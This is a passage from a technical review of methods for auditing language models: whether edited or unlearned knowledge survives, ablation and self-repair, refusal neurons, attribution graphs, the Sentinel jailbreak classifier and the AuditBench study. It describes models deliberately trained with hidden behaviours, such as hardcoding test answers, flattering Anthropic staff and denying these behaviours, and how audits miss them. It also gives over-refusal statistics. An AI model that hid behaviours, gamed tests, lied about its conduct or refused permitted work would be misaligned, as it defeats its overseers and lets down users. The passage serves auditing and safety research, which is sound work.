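*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the old answer survives, because its prompts don't mention that answer. The researchers edited three models with ROME and MEMIT. For each combination of model and method, they trained a single mask to bring back the old answers to many different questions by setting a small share of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. They then applied the mask to edits they hadn't used in training.

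The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. With them, the old answer was more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, compared with at most 7.2% without a mask. The masked model's top prediction also matched the original model's for 60% to 78% of the unseen edits, so the masks did more than make the new answer less likely.

These masks reverse new edits without being given the matrix Δ or the old answer. That is more surprising than undoing an edit by subtracting Δ, which anyone who has the matrix can do. Since the same mask restores different answers to different questions, the answers must come from the rest of the model. The unseen edits involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits, so the masks might work less well on other kinds of fact.

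Holmov and colleagues argue that the edited MLP writes an unusually strong signal, so attention in later layers reads more of that signal and less of the original fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) fits this account. It reports that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most of the shift towards the new answer, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together suppress the old one.

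Late attention therefore preserves the edit in these two studies but undoes it in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The prompts may explain the difference. On a plain prompt, the edited subject gives late heads a strong signal to read. When the prompt also names the old answer, the heads can read that instead. Researchers could test this explanation by following the same heads through both kinds of prompt. If this explanation is right, an edit that changes only MLP weights still depends on unedited attention weights, and an auditor who inspects only the edited matrix can't tell how well the edit will hold.

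### Should edits cover attention too?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, argue that MLP edits leave outdated knowledge in attention and that editors should change both. When they traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B, attention had a large effect in roughly the first five layers, as Choe and colleagues also found for Qwen models. Their method calculates one change for the MLPs' output matrices and another for the attention output matrices, then scales them:

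MLP change = (1 − α) Δ_MLP

attention change = α Δ_attention

Here α is attention's share of the total tracing effect. They set it to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. The table compares the success rate of joint editing with that of the best method that edits only MLPs:

| Model and dataset | 100 edits: joint, MLP only | 300 edits: joint, MLP only | 500 edits: joint, MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
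| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 92.7%, 91.7% | 87.8%, 84.3% | 86.2%, 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData | 92.5%, 90.2% | 84.5%, 78.9% | 77.8%, 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 97.0%, 96.9% | 94.0%, 95.0% | 92.1%, 91.1% |

Joint editing helped Mistral most, especially with 300 or 500 edits. It improved Qwen's results by about one point at most, and made them worse in one comparison. If leftover knowledge in attention were the main problem, the larger gains should appear in Qwen, where tracing attributed three times as large a share to attention as in Mistral. Qwen had less room to improve, though, so this evidence isn't decisive.

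These scores also measure only whether the new answer appears. On related questions whose answers should change with the edited fact, joint editing scored between 46% and 56% in the same comparisons, 0.2 to 2.8 points above the best MLP-only method. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the old answer returns, so their results are evidence that joint editing inserts facts more reliably, but not that it removes old ones.

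Changing more kinds of component can even make removal harder. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared which weight matrices to train to remove a whole skill or body of knowledge from a model. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on the unwanted material again to see how much came back. The most effective targets were the MLPs' first matrices, or the gate matrices in models whose MLPs have gates. Training attention's query and key matrices, or the MLPs' second matrices (the ones ROME and MEMIT edit), damaged general performance so much that it was better to leave them alone.

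Their explanation is that only the first matrix, or the gate, can switch a neuron off. If training keeps a neuron's activation at zero, no gradient flows through it during later fine-tuning, so its weights can't change. But the neuron's output vector w may still be there, along with whatever it stores. So a model could resist relearning because the neuron stays off, even though its contents remain. Sondej and colleagues leave open whether their method removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

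The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Sondej and colleagues removed broad capabilities from models with at most about 1 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues replaced single facts in models with about 7 billion. Joint editing also changes the attention output matrices, which were among the reasonable targets in the unlearning study. The comparison does suggest that covering both component types doesn't by itself make an edit safer. An auditor should ask how the developer chose the matrices and what happened when someone tried to restore the knowledge.

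### Audits that read the model's activations

An auditor can also look for leftover knowledge directly. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trains linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget. It then estimates how much of this information the original and unlearned models share. One main test uses profiles of invented authors, so the researchers can compare each unlearned model with one that never trained on the forgotten profiles.

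In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of shared information out of a possible 1 bit, while RMU, a method that disrupts a model's intermediate representations, left 0.08 bits. The model that had never seen the data had 0.002 bits, which suggests that the probes weren't simply recognising the topic of the text. SimNPO left 0.14 bits, although it scored almost the same as RMU on a standard test of outputs (0.73 and 0.72). However, the probes detect whether a model has seen a text, and a model might retain that information without being able to state the facts in the text.

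Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for something closer to the facts. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept the questions on which the model didn't produce it. They then took residual states from the middle and later layers, estimated how the remaining layers would usually transform them, and converted the result into vocabulary scores. If part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, they counted the name as accessible. With A as the share of questions where this happened, their score is:

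score = (A_unlearned − A_never trained) / (A_original − A_never trained)

A score of 0 matches a model that never trained on the forgotten authors, and 1 matches the original model. Of 398 published unlearned models, 85% had more access to the names than the never-trained model, and the median score was 0.69.

To test whether this mattered, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more of the answers (0.35). Among models that had passed the output test, where an auditor would most need the extra information, the correlation with answers recovered was only 0.18. The score also couldn't predict which facts would return (an AUC of 0.504), so while it can help flag a risky model, it can't certify that a particular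 fact is gone.

The two audits give different results for RMU. It left the least information in the test by Goel and colleagues, but its median score of 0.88 was among the worst of the eight methods that Song and colleagues compared. The audits measure different things, and results also depend heavily on the settings. RMU models that showed deep removal on a separate activation-patching test recovered none of the held-out answers after fine-tuning, while those with shallow removal recovered 69.5%. An auditor therefore has to test the particular model rather than rely on the name of the method.

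Neither audit covers edits like ROME's or measures attention and MLPs separately. But the audits' success suggests that the residual stream is a good place to look, since activations revealed leftovers that output tests had missed.

### What would support a claim of removal

A successful MLP edit changes the answer on the prompts the auditor tried, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the fact. A claim of removal needs tests that a model with a hidden copy of the fact would be likely to fail:

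| Check | Result that would support removal |
|---|---|
| Name the old answer in the prompt | It returns no more often than an unrelated answer named in the same way |
| Ask in other words, and ask questions that depend on the fact | The old answer doesn't appear or shape the reply |
| Read the residual stream on questions the model no longer answers | It holds no more trace of the fact than a model that never learned it |
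| Mask part of the edited matrix, or patch late attention | The old answer doesn't return |
| Fine-tune on related material that leaves the fact out | The fact returns no more often than in a never-trained model after the same fine-tuning |

The auditor should keep at least some of these checks separate from the developer's training. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower an accessibility score, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

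Two of the checks require a model that never learned the fact. For knowledge from pretraining, that usually means retraining a large model from scratch, which few developers would do for an audit. A cheaper option is to teach the model invented facts of the same kind, remove them with the same method, and run the checks on those. If the invented facts come back, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the real one was removed. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the real fact is gone, because it may have appeared in thousands of training documents and be stored in more places than the invented ones.

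## Can removing one component show how much it matters?

Ablating an attention head or an MLP can barely change the model's answers even when that component matters, because the rest of the model may make up for the loss. An auditor who clears the component on that evidence may therefore be wrong.

### How an important component can look unimportant

Suppose a head's own output raises the score of "Sorry" by 3. This is its *direct effect*. When an auditor removes the head, later layers change in a way that offsets 2 of the 3 points, so the score falls by only 1. *Self-repair* is the measured change minus the change in the head's direct effect:

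self-repair = (−1) − (−3) = 2

Those 2 points can arise in two ways:

| What the later layers do | Combined score, intact model | Combined score, head removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start adding 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Stop subtracting 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

Suppose a head adds 3 to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because the later layers' contribution rises by 2. If the later layers contributed nothing before and start adding 2, the head supplies the whole score in the intact model, and the measured effect of 1 badly understates its role. If they were subtracting 2 and stop, the head's net contribution really is 1, but the measurement hides two large, opposing contributions.

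Redundancy can hide a component completely. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour:

effect = 3 × max(A, B)

Each component counts as 1 when it works and 0 when the auditor ablates it. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the full effect of 3. If A is an attention head and B is an MLP, an auditor who ablates only attention will miss this, even if they ablate every head at once.

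The reverse test would reveal A's contribution, because restoring A alone after ablating both components brings back the full effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing a component from a working run and restoring it to a broken one measure different quantities. The difference between them is an interaction, or how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In one task on GPT-2 medium, the two tests' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of only 0.15.

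Interactions can even make a larger ablation do less damage. On the same task in GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the correct answer's lead by less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

That circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for supplying the answer, "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. Mary's lead over John fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

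Gong and colleagues prove that scores for single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method compares the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing the main heads. It identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. However, the auditor has to know already which heads are the main ones. Across four mechanisms, the method's ranking correlated only weakly with directly measured repair (0.12 on average).

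### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs that had been lowering that answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLPs, so an auditor looking for backups only among other attention heads would have missed it.

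The Hydra effect doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, because this model showed the effect and was trained without dropout. Dropout had been one earlier explanation, since it might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads in several model families and tested the effect on ordinary text. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the head's lost contribution. In many cases, a few MLP neurons did much of the repair because they counteracted the head's output less after it was removed. But for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. An auditor therefore can't assume that the neurons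 that compensate on one set of prompts will also do so on another.

Some repair involves no other component. Before a model computes its word scores, normalisation divides the final vector by a number S that reflects the vector's size. Removing a head often shrinks the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

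Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

An auditor can remove this source of repair by keeping S at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method identified the backup heads even more accurately (AUC 0.983), so normalisation doesn't explain those backups.

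The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero (zero ablation) reduced S on every token tested, while using the head's average output reduced it on 98.75%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

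### Does the opposition exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair after a component is removed is often the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. They studied four models that judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

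They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and v the value an experimenter substitutes for a. The *dose* is:

dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 substitutes the partner's activation. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −8/4 = −2, which pushes the neuron's signal past complete reversal instead of removing it.

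Mean ablation can also produce an extreme dose when the two activations are close together. The normal range is −1 to +1, but if the activations are 4.2 and 3.8 and the dataset average is 5, the dose is 2/0.4 = 5. Mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in the experiments.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, mostly MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. Within the normal range, 68 of them responded roughly along a line:

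contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of these 68 components, 52 were *counterweights*, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls. The other 16 were *relays*, whose contribution falls with it. Although the core neurons were all in MLPs, 18 of the 68 components were parts of attention heads, so attention can compensate for a loss in MLPs as well as the reverse.

One late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is a counterweight that can look like a backup. Its fitted line puts its contribution to the correct verdict at −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 at dose 0. An auditor who compared these values would see 1.16 points of repair, although the neuron opposes the correct verdict in both cases. At a dose of −7, far outside the normal range, its measured contribution was above +4. An extreme ablation can therefore make a component that normally opposes an answer appear to support it strongly.

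The gradual response is evidence against backups that switch on only after the core fails. Straight lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses. A curve matched those two doses better, so the evidence favors a smooth response over an exactly linear one.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair in the cases they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shrink the final vector.

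The dose account also covers part of the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had classed as backups. A head that contributes a little in the intact model, and steadily more as the main heads weaken, still acts as a backup for the auditor's purposes, because removing only the main heads understates how much they normally do.

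The distinction matters more for finding such components. In the four larger models, the alignment between a core neuron's output weights and a later direction's input weights helped predict the strength of the response, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. An auditor could use this alignment to choose candidates before ablating anything. A truly dormant backup might not be detectable this way, and Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that some exist. Their main experiments cover a single true-or-false task, so they don't show how much of the apparent repair of refusal has the same cause.

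Components often oppose each other even when none has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's updates in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between adjacent updates was about −0.2, and both attention and MLPs contributed to the reversal. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, so these corrections can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

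### Searching repeatedly for safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, designed a search that guards against several of these problems. They studied ten vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text. Their search for neurons that support refusal of harmful text had five steps:

1. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that a model refused from safe requests that it answered. This narrowed about a million candidate neurons to roughly 2,000.
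2. They replaced one candidate's activation at a time with its average on safe requests. Over 250 harmful requests, they measured how much this lowered the probability that the reply would begin with a refusal.
3. They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list, to learn how large an effect an ordinary neuron would have.
4. They corrected for the number of tests. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, 1,000 irrelevant neurons would produce about 50 false discoveries.
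5. They held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for up to three rounds.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three search rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. Ablating the full set lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate dataset.

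Some of the later neurons may not be backups. Each round could test only a limited number of candidates, so a larger first round might have found some of them. To check, the researchers could compare each later neuron's effect before and after ablating the first set, as Gong and colleagues do with attention heads.

Repeating the search also can't expose every kind of redundancy. If either of two neurons is enough for refusal, ablating just one has no effect. The first round therefore misses both, and the search never removes one to reveal the other. Finding such a pair requires ablating candidates together. Similarly, transplanting several blocks of weights together can have an effect that no single block has.

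Joint ablation also has limits, because removing many components can break the model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* ablated at most 3% of attention heads when measuring complete answers, because removing more could make text generation collapse.

Li and colleagues' results for images show why an unsuccessful search shouldn't rule out a model's components. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.1% of neutral requests paired with harmful images, but the search for neurons that respond to harmful images confirmed none. Ablating the neurons found with text lowered the refusal rate by 26.4 percentage points, leaving most refusals intact. The remaining refusals may depend on many neurons with small effects, or on attention patterns, which the study did not examine.

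Even a confirmed effect can be hard to interpret. In some of the models, ablating the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases, while a separate language model still classified many of the replies as refusals. An auditor who counted only phrases such as "I cannot" would overestimate the damage to safety.

### What an auditor can conclude

An ablation result applies to the prompts, replacement value and remaining components in the test:

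| Result | What the auditor can say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component changes behaviour more than ablating controls | The behaviour depends on this component under the tested conditions | How much the component contributes directly, and whether it also serves other purposes |
| Ablating one component changes little | The behaviour can continue without it under the tested conditions | Whether the component contributes strongly when present |
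| Ablating two components together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects | Their effects depend on each other | Whether one was dormant or both were already active |
| Ablating a whole group changes little | The behaviour can continue without that group | Whether components outside the group compensate |
| Restoring one component to a run with its group ablated brings the behaviour back | That component is enough, given the rest of the model | Whether another component would also be enough |

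A small effect from a single ablation is not enough to rule out a component's role in a behaviour. The auditor should also ablate the component together with plausible attention and MLP backups, and restore it alone while those backups are off. If the component still makes no difference, the auditor can say that it played no detectable part under those conditions, though an untested backup could still mask its role.

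## Do tools that cover both component types make audits better?

Auditors who want to check attention and MLPs together need tools that can trace a signal through both. For a time, the most detailed tracing method explained MLPs much better than attention. Researchers have since narrowed that gap, but they have done less to test whether the extra coverage improves safety decisions.

### Building an attribution graph

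An attribution graph is a map of the internal features that contributed to one output of a model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model that imitates all the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. A penalty keeps most features at zero, so only about a hundred are active at each token.
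2. They run the model on one prompt, put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and add back whatever it failed to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes".
3. They freeze every attention pattern and normalisation factor at its value from that run.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

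Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

influence = activation of the source × weight of the paths to the target

Suppose a feature for "explosive" has an activation of 4 at an early token, and one head carries it to the last position with an attention weight of 0.6. If the rest of the path has a weight of 0.5, the influence is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. The graph is computed with the 0.6 held fixed, so an auditor can see that the head copied the signal but not why it attended to that token. If a disguised version of the request lowered the attention weight to 0.05, the influence would fall to 0.1 and pruning might delete the link, leaving the auditor with no explanation for why the signal hadn't arrived.

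Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limit made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose among three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at option B, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

The account of the MLPs has gaps too. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Auditors probably most need explanations for disguised requests like this one.

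### Explaining where a head looks

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. They use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of more readable features. If a head at position t reads from position s, its score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

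score = sum over i, j of a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j) + bias and error terms

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features i and j at positions t and s, and v_i and v_j are their directions in the residual stream. A large positive term means this pair of features makes the head attend more to position s. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph to find out which heads they need to explain.

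In one case, the researchers asked Haiku to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow. Two groups of attention heads checked whether the colour matched the object. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads" did so when they clashed, as with a red banana. The two groups passed on different signals, which led to "Yes" or "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

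To test this explanation, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the input that determined where these heads attended. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention patterns would not have shown why different heads carried information from the same word in the two prompts, which was the main difference between the prompts.

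Transcoders give linear links through MLPs, but this method does not, so its MLP links may hold only for the prompt under study. It also explains each position's attention score separately, although the softmax makes the attention each position receives depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because something suppressed its score for another, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

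Self-repair also complicates the method. In a test of name copying, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. Their examples cover copying, antonyms, multiple choice and checking statements, so they don't show how well the method would explain a refusal.

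Single heads may also be the wrong unit to examine. In preliminary work (*Progress on Attention*), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse models of an attention layer in which several heads could carry one feature. When they limited each feature to one head, the models usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. An auditor who labels heads one at a time could therefore miss a signal that several heads carry together.

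Jermyn and colleagues also tried adding features from attention outputs to attribution graphs. This helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to predict from them. More coverage of attention seems to help most when it explains why a head attended to the positions it did.

### Training a model to use less attention

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each connection between two token positions. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key:

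probability that t can read from s = σ(q_t · k_s)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Further training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the error in predicting text below a set limit. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B 0.44%, with only slightly worse predictions.

The difference is clearest for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Ordinary GPT-2 needed more than forty heads to account for 80% of the link between features for "large" and the answer "small", while the sparse version needed five. This is a single favourable example, but over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90% of each link. Attributing a graph's links to attention also took minutes instead of hours.

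An auditor who examines a sparse copy of a model is auditing a different model. The copy may predict text almost as well as the original but refuse harmful requests through a different mechanism. This problem doesn't arise if the developer deploys the sparse model itself, but Draye and colleagues tested base models, so their results don't show whether a model would still refuse harmful requests after the training that makes it sparse.

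### Explaining why a probe fires

Most attribution graphs explain why a model produced its next word, so they may leave out information that the model represents internally but does not output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toxic quotation inside a neutral report. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed", even though it has represented the toxicity.

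Their method, concept-targeted attribution, builds the same kind of graph but traces the score of a linear probe on the residual stream. They compared this graph with the graph of the next word for the same prompt, and then removed the features that appeared in only one of them or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
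|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The features behind the toxicity probe are largely separate from those that determine the next word, whereas for truthfulness the shared features matter most. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph didn't lower the probe's score. None of the conditions removed random features for comparison, and a changed next word doesn't necessarily mean a different decision, so these results are weak evidence about whether recognition leads to refusal.

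The method is more useful for finding out what a probe has learned. Two features in the first layer accounted for much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. An auditor who saw this would have reason to test the probe on polite but dangerous requests. The truthfulness probe relied partly on a feature for place names, probably because many false statements in its data put cities in the wrong country.

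Concept-targeted attribution still builds its graph from transcoders that replace the MLPs. It can show which features led to the probe's score, but explaining why attention brought them together would require a method like Kamath et al.'s.

### A direct test of using both signals

The most direct evidence that covering both component types helps comes from Sentinel, which Weng and colleagues built on their measures of harm recognition in attention and refusal writing in MLPs. Sentinel reads these measures after a model has processed a request but before it replies. A classifier predicts whether the request is a jailbreak that will succeed, a harmful request the model will refuse, a safe request it will wrongly refuse, or a safe one it will answer. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither.

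The researchers tested it on eight models with reasoning off and counted three kinds of error:

- The *jailbreak* rate is the share of previously successful jailbreaks that the model still answers.
- The *ordinary refusal* rate is the share of everyday requests, all of which the model had answered before, that it now refuses.
- The *over-refusal* rate is the share of safe requests the model had wrongly refused before that it refuses again.

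The first and third groups consist of known failures, so their error rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use.

| Method | Jailbreak | Ordinary refusal | Over-refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% | 61.57% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% | 39.53% |
| Sentinel, attention only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% | 38.09% |
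| Sentinel, MLPs only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% | 34.96% |
| Sentinel, both | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% | 30.34% |

Using both attention and MLP signals lowered the average error by 4.62 percentage points compared with using MLP signals alone. About 85% of that gain came from fewer over-refusals, while the jailbreak rate fell by only two points.

The average also gives the three errors equal weight. Adding a safety reminder to every request stopped more jailbreaks than Sentinel did, but also led to many more refusals of safe requests. A developer that considered a jailbreak almost seven times as bad as either kind of unnecessary refusal would prefer this simpler method.

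Part of the gain may come from giving the classifier more numbers, since the full version reads two to seven attention layers and one to twelve MLP layers, depending on the model. To check this, the researchers averaged each signal into a single number. The error was then 42.96% with attention alone, 41.36% with MLPs alone and 39.34% with both. Compared with the better single signal for each model, using both lowered the error by 1.5 points on average (95% interval 0.28 to 3.10). The error was lower on six of the eight models, the same on one and slightly higher on the other.

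Even in this check, the joint classifier uses two numbers, while each baseline uses only one. A fairer baseline would use two numbers from the same component type. A baseline that used the residual stream before and after the same updates would test whether auditors gain anything from separating the two component types. Without these comparisons, the result supports using both signals over using either one, but it doesn't show that the residual stream is insufficient.

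Sentinel's task is also easier than an auditor's. It sorts requests into four known categories, using examples of each from the same model. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may not know what to look for or which prompts would trigger it.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested that harder job in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

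An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied plain-text openings for the investigated model to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals.

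White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped with only some of the models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. Steering towards honesty did worst, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

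These tools examined a small part of each model:

| White-box tool | Internal site |
|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty or confession | Adds a vector at layer 40, at every token |
| Sparse autoencoder | Finds features in activations at layer 50 |
| Vocabulary readout | Applies the unembedding matrix to activations at layer 50 |
| Activation oracle | Uses another model to describe activations at layer 40 in words |

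Sheshadri and colleagues call these sites "activations", but the operations suggest that they are residual stream states. None of the tools measures attention patterns or separates attention updates from MLP updates. AuditBench therefore compares prompting with reading or steering the residual stream at one depth, and doesn't test an audit that covers both component types.

The reasons for the failures suggest that better coverage would have prevented only some of them. In models that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Tools that returned attention and MLP features separately would have given it more results to interpret.

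In other cases, the white-box tools were probably run on the wrong prompts. Some models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. All of these tools except steering read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. With a black-box tool that made the model write user messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. Reading more components on the original 50 prompts might not have helped.

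White-box tools gave useful leads elsewhere. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, audits succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. With two of the black-box tools, they succeeded in 15. It is therefore reasonable to search widely with prompts first, then examine the model's internals on the prompts that produced something suspicious.

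### What developers do in practice

Developers' own pre-release audits typically involve prompting a model and observing its responses, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not specify which activations developers read when they look inside a model. Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini and the white-box tools in AuditBench, some of whose authors work at Anthropic, suggest that developers read the residual stream. But the Gemini probes check users' requests and AuditBench is a research benchmark, so neither establishes what developers read in their own audits.

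Kane and colleagues propose a test in which the auditor doesn't have to choose a component. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it more widely with fewer parameters. They measure this as:

recovered share = behaviour score with a fraction p of the parameters trained / score with all of them trained

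Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is known to sometimes claim to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model. The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from.

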